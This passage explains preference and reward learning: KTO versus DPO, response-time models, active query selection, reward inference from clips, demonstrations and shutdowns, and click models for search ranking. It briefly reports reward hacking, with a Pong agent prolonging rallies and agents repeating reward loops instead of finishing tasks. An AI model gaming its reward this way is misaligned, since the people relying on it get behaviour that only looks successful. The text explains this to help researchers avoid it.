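KTO did about as well as DPO or better in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although the researchers had split each pair into one good and one bad example. One model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model did better with KTO than with DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

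Another test used only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers above reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points each way, so the two ranges overlap.

These labels came from datasets of comparisons, so a "good" answer was one preferred over another answer to the same prompt. The experiments don't show how well KTO works with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who have different standards. Researchers have since applied KTO to other kinds of model, for example in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), and to factual accuracy in reasoning models, in *MR-Align* (2025).

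### Response times

Choices alone can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous medical advice in the earlier example, but people may decide faster when they care more.

The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes how this could work. While a person compares A with B, evidence builds up from zero. It drifts at an average rate of d = u(A) − u(B), with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher threshold, and so is slower but more consistent. The model gives

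P(A over B) = σ(2ad)

average decision time = (a/d) · tanh(ad), or a² if d = 0,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. With a = 1, the formulas give:

| Score gap d | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

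It would take hundreds of choices to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 4, but the decision time for the larger gap is half as long. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals d/a, which gives the gaps up to a common scale. Decision time excludes the time a person needs to read the options, so the reading time has to be known or estimated.

#### Guarantees and simulations

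*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves how much response times can help when scores are linear in the features. If only choices are recorded, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, because people almost always make the same choice when one option scores much higher than the other. Adding response times reduces this growth to polynomial. The method makes rough estimates of the scores and the average decision times, then corrects the scores with a loss designed so that small errors in the rough estimates have little effect.

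The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model. The experiments don't test that assumption, because the researchers simulated all the response times, including those in the experiment with images from a real preference dataset.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model of decisions to study programs that adapt to a new person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that these programs can't adapt to every possible person from choices alone, but can if they also use response times.

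#### A test on recorded times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within groups, such as judgments by the same person, because some people are always slow. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to faster choices. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance.

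The method did poorly with the real response times recorded in the MultiPref dataset. The researchers suggest this is because annotators also had to fill in other fields, such as reasons for their choice, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.

Using agreement among four annotators instead of response times raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry model. How strongly annotators said they preferred an answer added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But measuring agreement is expensive because it takes several people per pair. So far, only theory and simulations support using response times to train chatbots, and this test on recorded times is evidence against it.

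### Choosing which pairs to ask about

If every answer is correct, a well-chosen comparison halves the number of possible rankings, while a badly chosen one may rule out none of them. Active selection means using the current model to choose the next question.

A simple rule is to ask about the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one item beats the other with probability p, the comparison's information about their score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

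But a prediction of 50% can reflect either uncertainty about the woman's preference or knowledge that she is indifferent. Suppose the gap between two flats is either 2 or −2, with equal probability. Her answer then provides 0.47 bits of information about which it is. If she is instead known to be indifferent between two nearly identical flats, her answer provides no information. A better rule is therefore to choose pairs for which plausible versions of the model give different predictions.

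#### Dueling bandits

A system often has to learn while people use it. In the dueling bandit problem, the system repeatedly shows a user two options, observes which one the user picks, and tries to show good options along the way. A search engine can do something similar with interleaved search results.

The usual measure of cost is regret. If the system shows options i and j, and the best option is b, the regret for that round is

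½ · [P(b over i) − ½] + ½ · [P(b over j) − ½].

For example, suppose wine A beats B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time. Showing B and C adds 0.35 to the regret, and showing A and B adds 0.15. Showing A against itself adds no regret but gives no information, so the system has to balance learning against serving the user well. With good algorithms, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This definition of regret needs an option that beats all the others, which doesn't exist if preferences are circular.

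#### Successive elimination

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses an algorithm for the related problem of finding the best option within a fixed amount of the user's time. Suppose there are 16 flats, and each flat's score is a weighted sum of its features.

1. Divide the available time into four phases.
2. Give each pair of flats a probability of being shown. Choose these probabilities to make the estimated score gaps between the remaining flats as precise as possible, judged by the least precise gap.
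3. Draw pairs with these probabilities, and record the user's choices and decision times until the phase's time runs out.
4. For each pair, divide the average choice by the average decision time. Fit the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression.
5. Score the remaining flats and drop the lower half.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until one flat remains, and recommend it.

The algorithm is designed to minimise the probability of a wrong final recommendation, not regret. It may even show two flats it has already dropped if comparing them helps to estimate a weight. This would add to the regret, but it does not make a wrong recommendation more likely.

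The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three datasets and used it to simulate their answers. Using decision times in step 4 led to fewer wrong recommendations than using choices alone. A version that used only choices and favoured close pairs did worse than both. It had to estimate which pairs were close, and people take longer to answer questions about such pairs, which left time for fewer questions.

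#### When the model is wrong

Active selection can also keep a program's mistakes from being found. Suppose the woman likes to be near the sea, but not right on the beach, where it is noisy. The program assumes that her score changes linearly with distance. She prefers 1 km to 2 km and 2 km to 3 km, so the program predicts with near certainty that she would choose a beachfront flat over one 1 km away. Because that prediction is nearly certain, the program doesn't ask her to compare the two. It keeps asking about pairs whose outcome is less certain, such as flats at similar distances with different prices, and goes on recommending the beachfront flat.

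A simple safeguard is to choose some of the pairs at random. If the program gets many of these wrong despite being confident, its assumptions are probably false. The drawback is that many of the random questions will have obvious answers.

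## Inferring rewards from clips, demonstrations, corrections and other choices

Some preferences are about sequences of actions. A robot that carries a cup across a room makes hundreds of small decisions, but a person who watches two attempts may say only that the second was better. The program then has to work out which moments made it better. Researchers call a sequence of situations and actions a trajectory, and they usually assume that the person's preferences come from a reward, a number assigned to each step. If a program can infer the reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy to collect as much of it as possible.

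### Comparing short clips

The usual method is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. A neural network predicts a reward for each step, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of σ(R₁ − R₂) that the person prefers clip 1. Training adjusts the network to fit the answers.

One comparison can't show which step mattered, because training raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip equally and lowers the reward of every step in the other. Suppose a robot waits and then picks up a cup in one clip, and waits and then knocks it over in the other. Waiting occurs in both, so the two changes to its reward cancel. But if the robot also waves its arm in the better clip, waving gets as much credit as picking up the cup. Training corrects that mistake only when waving appears in losing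 clips too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for fairly complex behaviour. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent did better than with standard training at the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

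The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was then trained only on the agent's early behaviour, and maximising its predictions sometimes led to strange results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This is reward hacking, where an agent raises the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. People therefore need to keep judging new clips as the policy changes.

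### Summed reward or regret

People may not judge clips by adding up rewards. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in another, two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 split, but nearly everyone would prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from situation s onward. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip with total reward R is

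V(start) − [R + V(end)].

The van starts with V = −5. Driving toward the destination has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and driving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret, so the probability of preferring the first clip is σ(4), or 98%.

When outcomes are uncertain, regret depends on the decision, not on luck. Suppose a gamble wins a prize or loses 10 points with equal probability, and a safe option is worth 0. Someone who judges by summed reward without error prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these judgments can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even when it loses, and the safe option if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine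 which policies are best, while comparisons based on summed reward may not.

When clips have equal length, comparing their summed rewards also cannot detect a constant added to every step. Adding 2 to the reward of each step leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but the van now gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it does best by never arriving. Making every attempt last equally long avoids this.

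To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught subjects the rewards of a delivery game, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57% (average log-loss 0.57), compared with 54% for summed reward (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69), so regret fits better but neither model fits well. Learning by regret also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models always produced it when there were many. The regret model assumes people can recognise the best decision, which they often can't in difficult tasks.

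Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* why methods based on summed reward can work even if people judge by regret. A program that wrongly assumes summed reward learns the negative of each action's regret as its reward. The best action in every situation then gets 0 and all others get less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. But if estimation errors give some loop of actions a positive total, the agent can gain more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

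People's judgments also depend on their training and on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used one game to train ten people to judge by summed reward and ten to judge by regret, then had them compare clips from another game. The training shifted judgments toward summed reward but not toward regret, possibly because calculating regret was tiring. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained people's judgments better than the summed-reward model fitted those of people trained to use it. In a separate comparison with nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved judgments slightly toward summed reward.

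The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end, provided that each action has only one possible outcome. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human judgments of whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to learn which moments mattered. *SP3O* (2026) keeps short clips and uses a model between the two, on the grounds that viewers can extrapolate what would happen next. The choice of model matters less for chatbots, because most training compares single answers rather than long sequences of decisions.

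### Feedback as a choice from a set

People also reveal what they want by showing a robot what to do, pushing it or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices that tend to favour higher reward. This is the general scheme mentioned in the first section. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

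P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where r gives the total reward of a trajectory and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. As before, a larger β means more consistent choices. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Signal | Set of options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips shown | The clip itself |
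| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or continuing as planned |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The human actions that could have led to that state |

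The last row is the least obvious. Suppose a robot can reach a door by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. The carpet's condition suggests that people have avoided walking on it. This is evidence because the carpet could have been dirty, even though nobody left it clean as a message to the robot.

The literal meaning of feedback can be misleading. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "Stand still". Similarly, people tend to reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret punishment as the person choosing the behaviour they expected over what the robot did.

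### Updating on a demonstration and a shutdown

Suppose a robot has to fetch something from the other side of a room with a rug in the middle. It considers two possible rewards equally likely:

| Candidate reward | Cross the rug | Go around | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug is fine | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep off the rug | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The woman who owns the robot demonstrates the task by walking around the rug. With β = 1, the probability of this demonstration under "the rug is fine" is

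e² / (e³ + e² + e⁰) = 0.26.

Under "keep off the rug" it is

e² / (e⁻¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.84.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of "keep off the rug" rises from 50% to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.26), or about 76%.

Later the robot heads for the rug anyway, and she switches it off before it gets there. The choice is now between stopping, which is worth 0, and crossing. She would switch it off with probability σ(−3) = 0.05 if the rug is fine and σ(1) = 0.73 if it isn't. Multiplying these by the previous probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of "keep off the rug" to 98%. Multiplying is correct only if the two signals are independent given the reward. If she switched the robot off because of the same passing worry that made her walk around the rug, the robot counts the same evidence twice.

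### Wrong options and wrong rationality

Nobody tells the robot what the options were, so it may assume the wrong ones. Suppose a chair was blocking the rug when the woman gave her demonstration. She could only go around or stay put, and both candidate rewards give going around the same probability, 0.88, so the correct estimate for "keep off the rug" is still 50%. A robot that didn't notice the chair arrives at 76%. Repeating the demonstration with the chair in place would make that robot more confident without giving it any evidence about the reward.

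Assuming the wrong β causes errors even if the options are right. The same demonstration raises the probability of "keep off the rug" to 53% with β = 0.1 and to 99% with β = 5. If the robot assumes a high β, meaning that people hardly ever make mistakes, it will draw a strong conclusion from a single accidental press of the off switch.

Behaviour alone isn't enough to estimate both β and r, because it can't separate how rational people are from what they want. The formula contains only the product of β and r, so doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. More seriously, someone who always picks the best option under one reward makes the same choices as someone who always picks the worst option under the opposite reward. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that no one can learn both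 a person's rationality and their preferences from observation without further assumptions about what is good for that person. In practice, it is reasonable to assume that people usually choose what they want, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

### Copying a demonstration or inferring its purpose

A demonstration can also serve as a labelled example for supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the person's action as the correct output. Training a policy to copy these actions requires no reward, set of options or model of rationality.

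However, copying an action doesn't reveal its purpose. If the rug moves to the other side of the room, a robot that has only copied the woman's path may keep avoiding the spot where the rug was and walk straight over the rug. If it has inferred "keep off the rug", it can plan a new path. Inferring the reward also lets the robot treat one clumsy turn as an error, whereas a robot that copies her may learn the turn.

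Copying is better when the demonstrations are good and the new situations resemble the old ones, because a wrongly inferred reward can lead to behaviour that no one demonstrated. Neither approach helps much if people can't perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is hard to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, though a person can still recognise a good backflip.

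### What unlimited data can identify

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person, several rewards may fit the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the table, "noisy" means that people follow the formula above with a known β. The table leaves out steps that can never happen.

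| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Perfect demonstrations | Nearly everything except which actions are best in the situations shown |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the step rewards and which are zero |

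Shaping means adding bonuses that cancel out over a whole trajectory. For example, a robot could gain 5 points for picking up a cup and lose 5 for putting it down. In general, the reward of a step from s to s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each situation and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. Over a whole trajectory these changes add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does, so they don't affect which policy is best. Comparing short pieces of trajectories can reveal shaping because a piece may include picking up the cup but not putting it down.

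The comparisons in the first row of the table can distinguish −1 per step from +1, unlike those in the van example, because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between pieces of different lengths, including a single step against an empty piece. Comparing a step with nothing shows whether its reward is positive or negative, which comparisons between equal-length clips can't show.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because error rates can show the size of a difference in reward. Few people's errors will follow the assumed formula exactly, so the first row is a best case.

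Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent acts in the environment where it learned. Every kind of data in the table except error-free comparisons determines an optimal policy there. Moving to another environment can make the ambiguity matter. Suppose a robot slips half the time when it steps on ice, and noisy demonstrations show that this step has an average reward of 1. The rewards could be −10 for slipping and 12 for not slipping, or they could be 0 and 2. On a floor where the robot slips 90% of the time, the average is −7.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, the demonstrations place no limit on the average reward of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

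### Combining several signals

Different kinds of feedback can complement each other. Jeon and colleagues tested a program that chose which kind to request next. It did best by requesting demonstrations early, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons later, to refine the estimate.

Larian, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). They measured how much of the space of possible rewards each kind of feedback left when used alone. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one implies that the chosen actions are at least as good as many alternatives. A comparison, a correction or an emergency stop rules out only the rewards that violate one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections,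 demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can involve any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while demonstrations show only what is best.

More feedback in the same environment can't remove every ambiguity, so Larian and colleagues also designed an algorithm that first picks a varied set of environments and then picks feedback within them. This led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. But the algorithm chooses feedback as a teacher who already knows the true reward would. A person whose preferences the program is still learning may not be able to state them, and can't choose examples this precisely.

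Combining kinds of feedback doesn't always help. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of feedback on groups of similar situations, in ten environments. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. Averaging all six reward models did as well as the best single one for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but for a walking robot the average was no better than a typical single model. How closely a learned reward matched the true one poorly predicted how well the agent performed. All the feedback came from programs with access to the true reward, with random noise added in some tests, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds real people give most reliably.

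When people can choose how to respond, the choice itself may be informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a small correction wouldn't have been enough. People can also rearrange the robot's surroundings, an option that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) considers alongside pushing the robot. A robot that doesn't account for this option may infer that a woman who moves a vase out of its way was happy with its path, because she didn't push its arm.

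## Reading preferences from clicks on ranked results

A click on a search result is also a choice from a set, but the set is unknown because it includes only the results the person looked at. People mostly look at the top of the list, so a page at rank 10,000 gets practically no clicks even if it is the best answer to the query. They also pick the most promising result they see, so a click on a poor page may only mean that its neighbours looked worse.

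A click can't be read as a judgment that a page is relevant. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) gives an example from a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages. The search engine used three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Yet over about 1,400 queries, the average rank of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three.

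### Clicks as comparisons

Joachims's solution was to treat clicks as pairwise comparisons. If people read from the top down, someone who clicks on a result has seen the results above it and passed over the ones she didn't click. Joachims therefore inferred that she prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it.

Suppose a search returns five pages and the user clicks on pages 1 and 4. The rule that a clicked page is preferred to any unclicked page ranked above it gives only two of the ten possible comparisons: 4 over 2 and 4 over 3. The click on page 1 gives none, because there is nothing above it. We also can't compare 1 with 4, since she clicked on both, or say anything about 5, which she may not have seen.

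Every comparison from this rule contradicts the order on the screen. The rule can show that page 4 should have been above page 2, but never that page 1 belonged first. A program trained only on such comparisons could satisfy all of them by reversing every list. To keep the learned ranking close to the original ones, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked page, each placing it above a random candidate page.

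For the experiment, Joachims built Striver, a website that sent each query to five search engines, including Google, and reordered their combined results. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it in the autumn of 2001. Joachims trained the ranking SVM described earlier on their clicks from 260 queries. The learned weights made sense for this group. For example, they raised pages from CiteSeer, an online library of scientific papers, and lowered pages with long URLs.

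### Interleaving

The next step was to find out whether people preferred the new ranking to Google's. Interleaving does this by merging the two rankings into one list, so that a user who reads down to any point has seen nearly the same number of top results from each. The user can't tell which ranking a result came from.

Suppose ranking A starts with pages p, q and r, and ranking B starts with q, t and p. Taking results from each in turn and leaving out repeats gives the list p, q, t, r. A user who clicks on p and r has seen the top three of both rankings. Both clicked pages are in A's top three but only one is in B's, so this search counts as a win for A. Over many searches, the wins and losses form a set of pairwise comparisons between the two rankings. It is best to choose at random which ranking goes first, since the first result attracts extra clicks.

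| Striver's learned ranking against | Wins | Losses | Equal clicks | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSN Search | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| A simple merger of five engines | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But the learned ranking could use Google's ranking as an input, and it was trained on clicks from the same small group that tested it. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred searches are enough to adapt a ranking to a group with similar interests, but not that Striver was a better search engine for everyone.

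### What eye movements show

The rule assumes that people have seen the results above a click. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to check how people read results in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*. A longer article, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), extends that work. Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The researchers got usable eye recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

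The students mostly read from the top down. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time.

They looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked much more often on the first. This could simply mean that Google usually put the better page first. To find out, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students in the second phase, and reversed the whole page of results for others. Judges who saw the results in random order then rated how promising each one looked. These are the counts for the original and swapped lists together:

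| Judges' opinion | Student clicked only on the first result | Student clicked only on the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First result better | 34 | 2 |
| Second result better | 15 | 9 |

Students more often chose the first result, even when the second was better. The researchers call this trust bias, because they suspect people trusted Google to put the best result on top.

Relevance still affected which results students clicked. When the list was reversed, the average rank of clicked results moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did look further down the list for better pages. But the results they clicked were less relevant than those clicked by students who saw the normal order.

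#### Agreement with judges

The researchers tested several ways to turn clicks into comparisons, and measured how often the judges had the same preference:

| Rule | First phase | Reversed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over unclicked results above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| Last clicked result over unclicked results above it | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2% | 28.6% |
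| Clicked result over an unclicked one just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |

Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time in the first phase, so Joachims's rule came fairly close to matching a human judge. The rule also worked about as well on reversed lists, because it counts only cases where the user went against the order on the screen. The last rule scores highest in the first phase but mostly repeats Google's own order. A user who always clicked the first result without reading anything would have scored 62.4% on it. The 28.6% figure comes from very few cases.

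Comparisons can also involve results from two searches. Someone who searches for "oed", clicks on nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks on a result has shown what the first search should have found. When a search got no clicks and a later one on the same question did, judges preferred the clicked page to the top result of the earlier search 85.4% of the time. When judging pages, two judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

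The participants were young and experienced with search engines, and results pages have changed since then, so the exact viewing rates may not apply today.

#### Time spent on the page

People decide whether to click by reading a short summary, so a click is better evidence about the summary than about the page. In the second phase, the basic rule's preferences matched the judges' 83.1% of the time when the judges rated summaries and 78.2% when they rated pages.

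Dwell time, which is how long the user stays on the page, could supply the missing information. Someone who returns to the results after three seconds probably didn't find what the summary promised. However, the earlier studies that Joachims and colleagues review in the 2007 article disagree about how informative dwell time is. Two found that people spent longer reading news stories that interested them. In a study of search, Kelly and Belkin found that reading time didn't indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A person who needs a phone number, for example, may leave a relevant page after five seconds. Fox and colleagues predicted relevance well by combining reading time with other signals, such as how the user left the results page. Dwell time is therefore more useful as one of several signals than by itself.

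### Correcting for position

Joachims's rule discards much of the data, including every click on a top result. An alternative is to keep all the clicks and correct for where each result appeared. The simplest way uses the examination model, in which a click requires that the user looks at the result and then finds it relevant:

P(click at rank k) = p(k) · r

Here p(k) is the chance that a user looks at rank k, and r is the result's relevance, meaning the chance that a user who looks at the result will click it.

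Suppose users click the first result in 20% of searches and the second in 15%. If everyone looks at the first result but only half of users look at the second, the first result's relevance is 0.20 / 1 = 0.20 and the second's is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. The second result is more relevant, although it gets fewer clicks.

#### Inverse-propensity weighting

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) turns this correction into a training method. Let c be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The average of c is p(k) · r, so the average of c / p(k) is r. Each click at rank k should therefore count 1 / p(k) times. In 1,000 searches, the 200 clicks on the first result count as 200, and the 150 clicks on the second count as 300. Statisticians call p(k) the propensity, so this method is called inverse-propensity weighting.

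The same weights can evaluate a ranking that nobody has seen yet. Let the cost of a ranking be the sum of the ranks of its relevant results, so lower is better. If the new ranking would put result x at rank m(x), and the log shows x at rank k(x), then the estimated cost is

Σ m(x) · c(x) / p(k(x)).

The estimate's average is Σ m(x) · r(x), the true loss. Unclicked results add nothing to the sum, so there is no need to decide whether the user disliked them or never saw them. The estimate is correct only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen.

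Joachims and colleagues again use the ranking SVM to train a ranking. Each clicked result should score higher than all other candidates for that query, and they multiply the penalty for failing by 1 / p(k).

#### Estimating the chances by swapping results

A search engine can estimate p(k) with a small experiment. For a random share of searches, it swaps the first result with the one at rank k. The result that normally comes first is equally relevant in both places, so any difference in its click rate must come from its position. If that result gets clicks in 20% of searches at rank 1 and 10% at rank 2, then p(2) is half of p(1). These ratios are enough, because multiplying every p(k) by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest loss.

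#### Small chances

If few users look at a rank, the estimate depends on a handful of clicks with large weights. This table shows the effect for a result with relevance 0.30 and 1,000 searches:

| Chance of looking | Expected clicks | Weight of each click | Standard error of the relevance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 100 | 0.173 |

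In the last row, a single accidental click raises the estimate by 0.1. The usual remedy, clipping, replaces every chance below some threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, each click in the last row would count 10 times instead of 100. The estimate would be much more stable, but it would average 0.03 instead of 0.30.

#### Tests of the correction

In simulations, the weighted method kept improving with more clicks and approached the performance of training on experts' labels. The unweighted method did better when there were few clicks, but it soon stopped improving because more data can't remove its bias. Overestimating the small chances did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse.

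Joachims and colleagues also tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, using a week of swaps and three weeks of clicks. In interleaved searches, the weighted ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking 87 to 48, with 83 ties. It beat a ranking trained on unweighted clicks 95 to 60, with 102 ties.

#### Trust and unseen results

The examination model attributes position effects to attention alone, which doesn't fit the eye-tracking results. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more, which suggests they trusted the ranking. A swap experiment would include the effect of this trust in p(k). Dividing by p(k) is still correct if trust multiplies every result's click rate by the same factor, but it may not. Suppose being first adds 10 percentage points to any result's click rate. A good page then rises from 30% to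 40%, and a bad one from 5% to 15%. The good page's rate must be divided by 1.33 and the bad page's by 3, so no single p(1) can correct both.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods still mainly correct position bias. It also points to selection bias, which arises because users can choose only from the results the engine showed them. Weighting clicks can't fix this, because a result with no chance of being seen gets no clicks to weight. The paper's method penalises a model when its relevance estimates contain information about the biases, and it improved rankings on standard benchmarks.

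### When relevance and position can't be separated

Many companies skip the swap experiment and try to estimate relevance and position effects together from ordinary logs, which may be impossible. If the two results in the example never change places, a 0.5 chance that a user looks at rank 2 implies that the second result's relevance is 0.30, but a chance of 0.75 implies 0.20, and a chance of 1 implies 0.15. All three pairs of values fit the clicks perfectly, but which result is better depends on which pair is correct.

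*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out when two-tower models, which are popular in industry, can separate a page's relevance from the effect of its position. In these models, one neural network scores the page's relevance from its features, another scores the effect of its position, and the logistic function turns the sum of the two scores into a click probability. After training, the search engine ranks pages using only the relevance network.

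If each page has its own relevance score, some pages must appear at more than one position, and these pages must link every position to every other, directly or through other positions. Comparisons between wines had to meet the same condition. If the model instead predicts relevance from features, similar pages can take the place of identical ones. When nearly identical pages appear at ranks 1 and 2, the difference in their click rates must come from position. But the more features the model uses, the fewer pages are nearly identical, and a very flexible network can give similar pages very different scores.

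Earlier studies found that two-tower models got worse when their training clicks came from a better search engine, which is worrying because companies keep improving their engines. Hager and colleagues prove that the quality of the engine that produced the clicks makes no difference if the data meet the conditions above and the model can represent how users click.

The old engine's rankings can bias the new model's estimates when that model is misspecified. Suppose the old engine used an unrecorded business rule that put good pages on top. The new model doesn't include that rule, so it may wrongly attribute those pages' extra clicks to their position. In one simulation, the researchers hid 36 of the old engine's 136 features from the model. This distorted the estimated position effects, especially when the old engine rarely varied its rankings. Giving more weight to pages in positions where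 the engine seldom put them reduced the distortion, but had no effect when the engine never varied its rankings.

Standard methods also do not show when the data are inadequate. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that these methods return a single number for each chance and each relevance, even when many other values would fit equally well. Their model returns a range of plausible values instead. They acknowledge that, in theory, their training objective favours shrinking each range to a point, so the ranges are only a rough guide.

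### The test on Baidu's data

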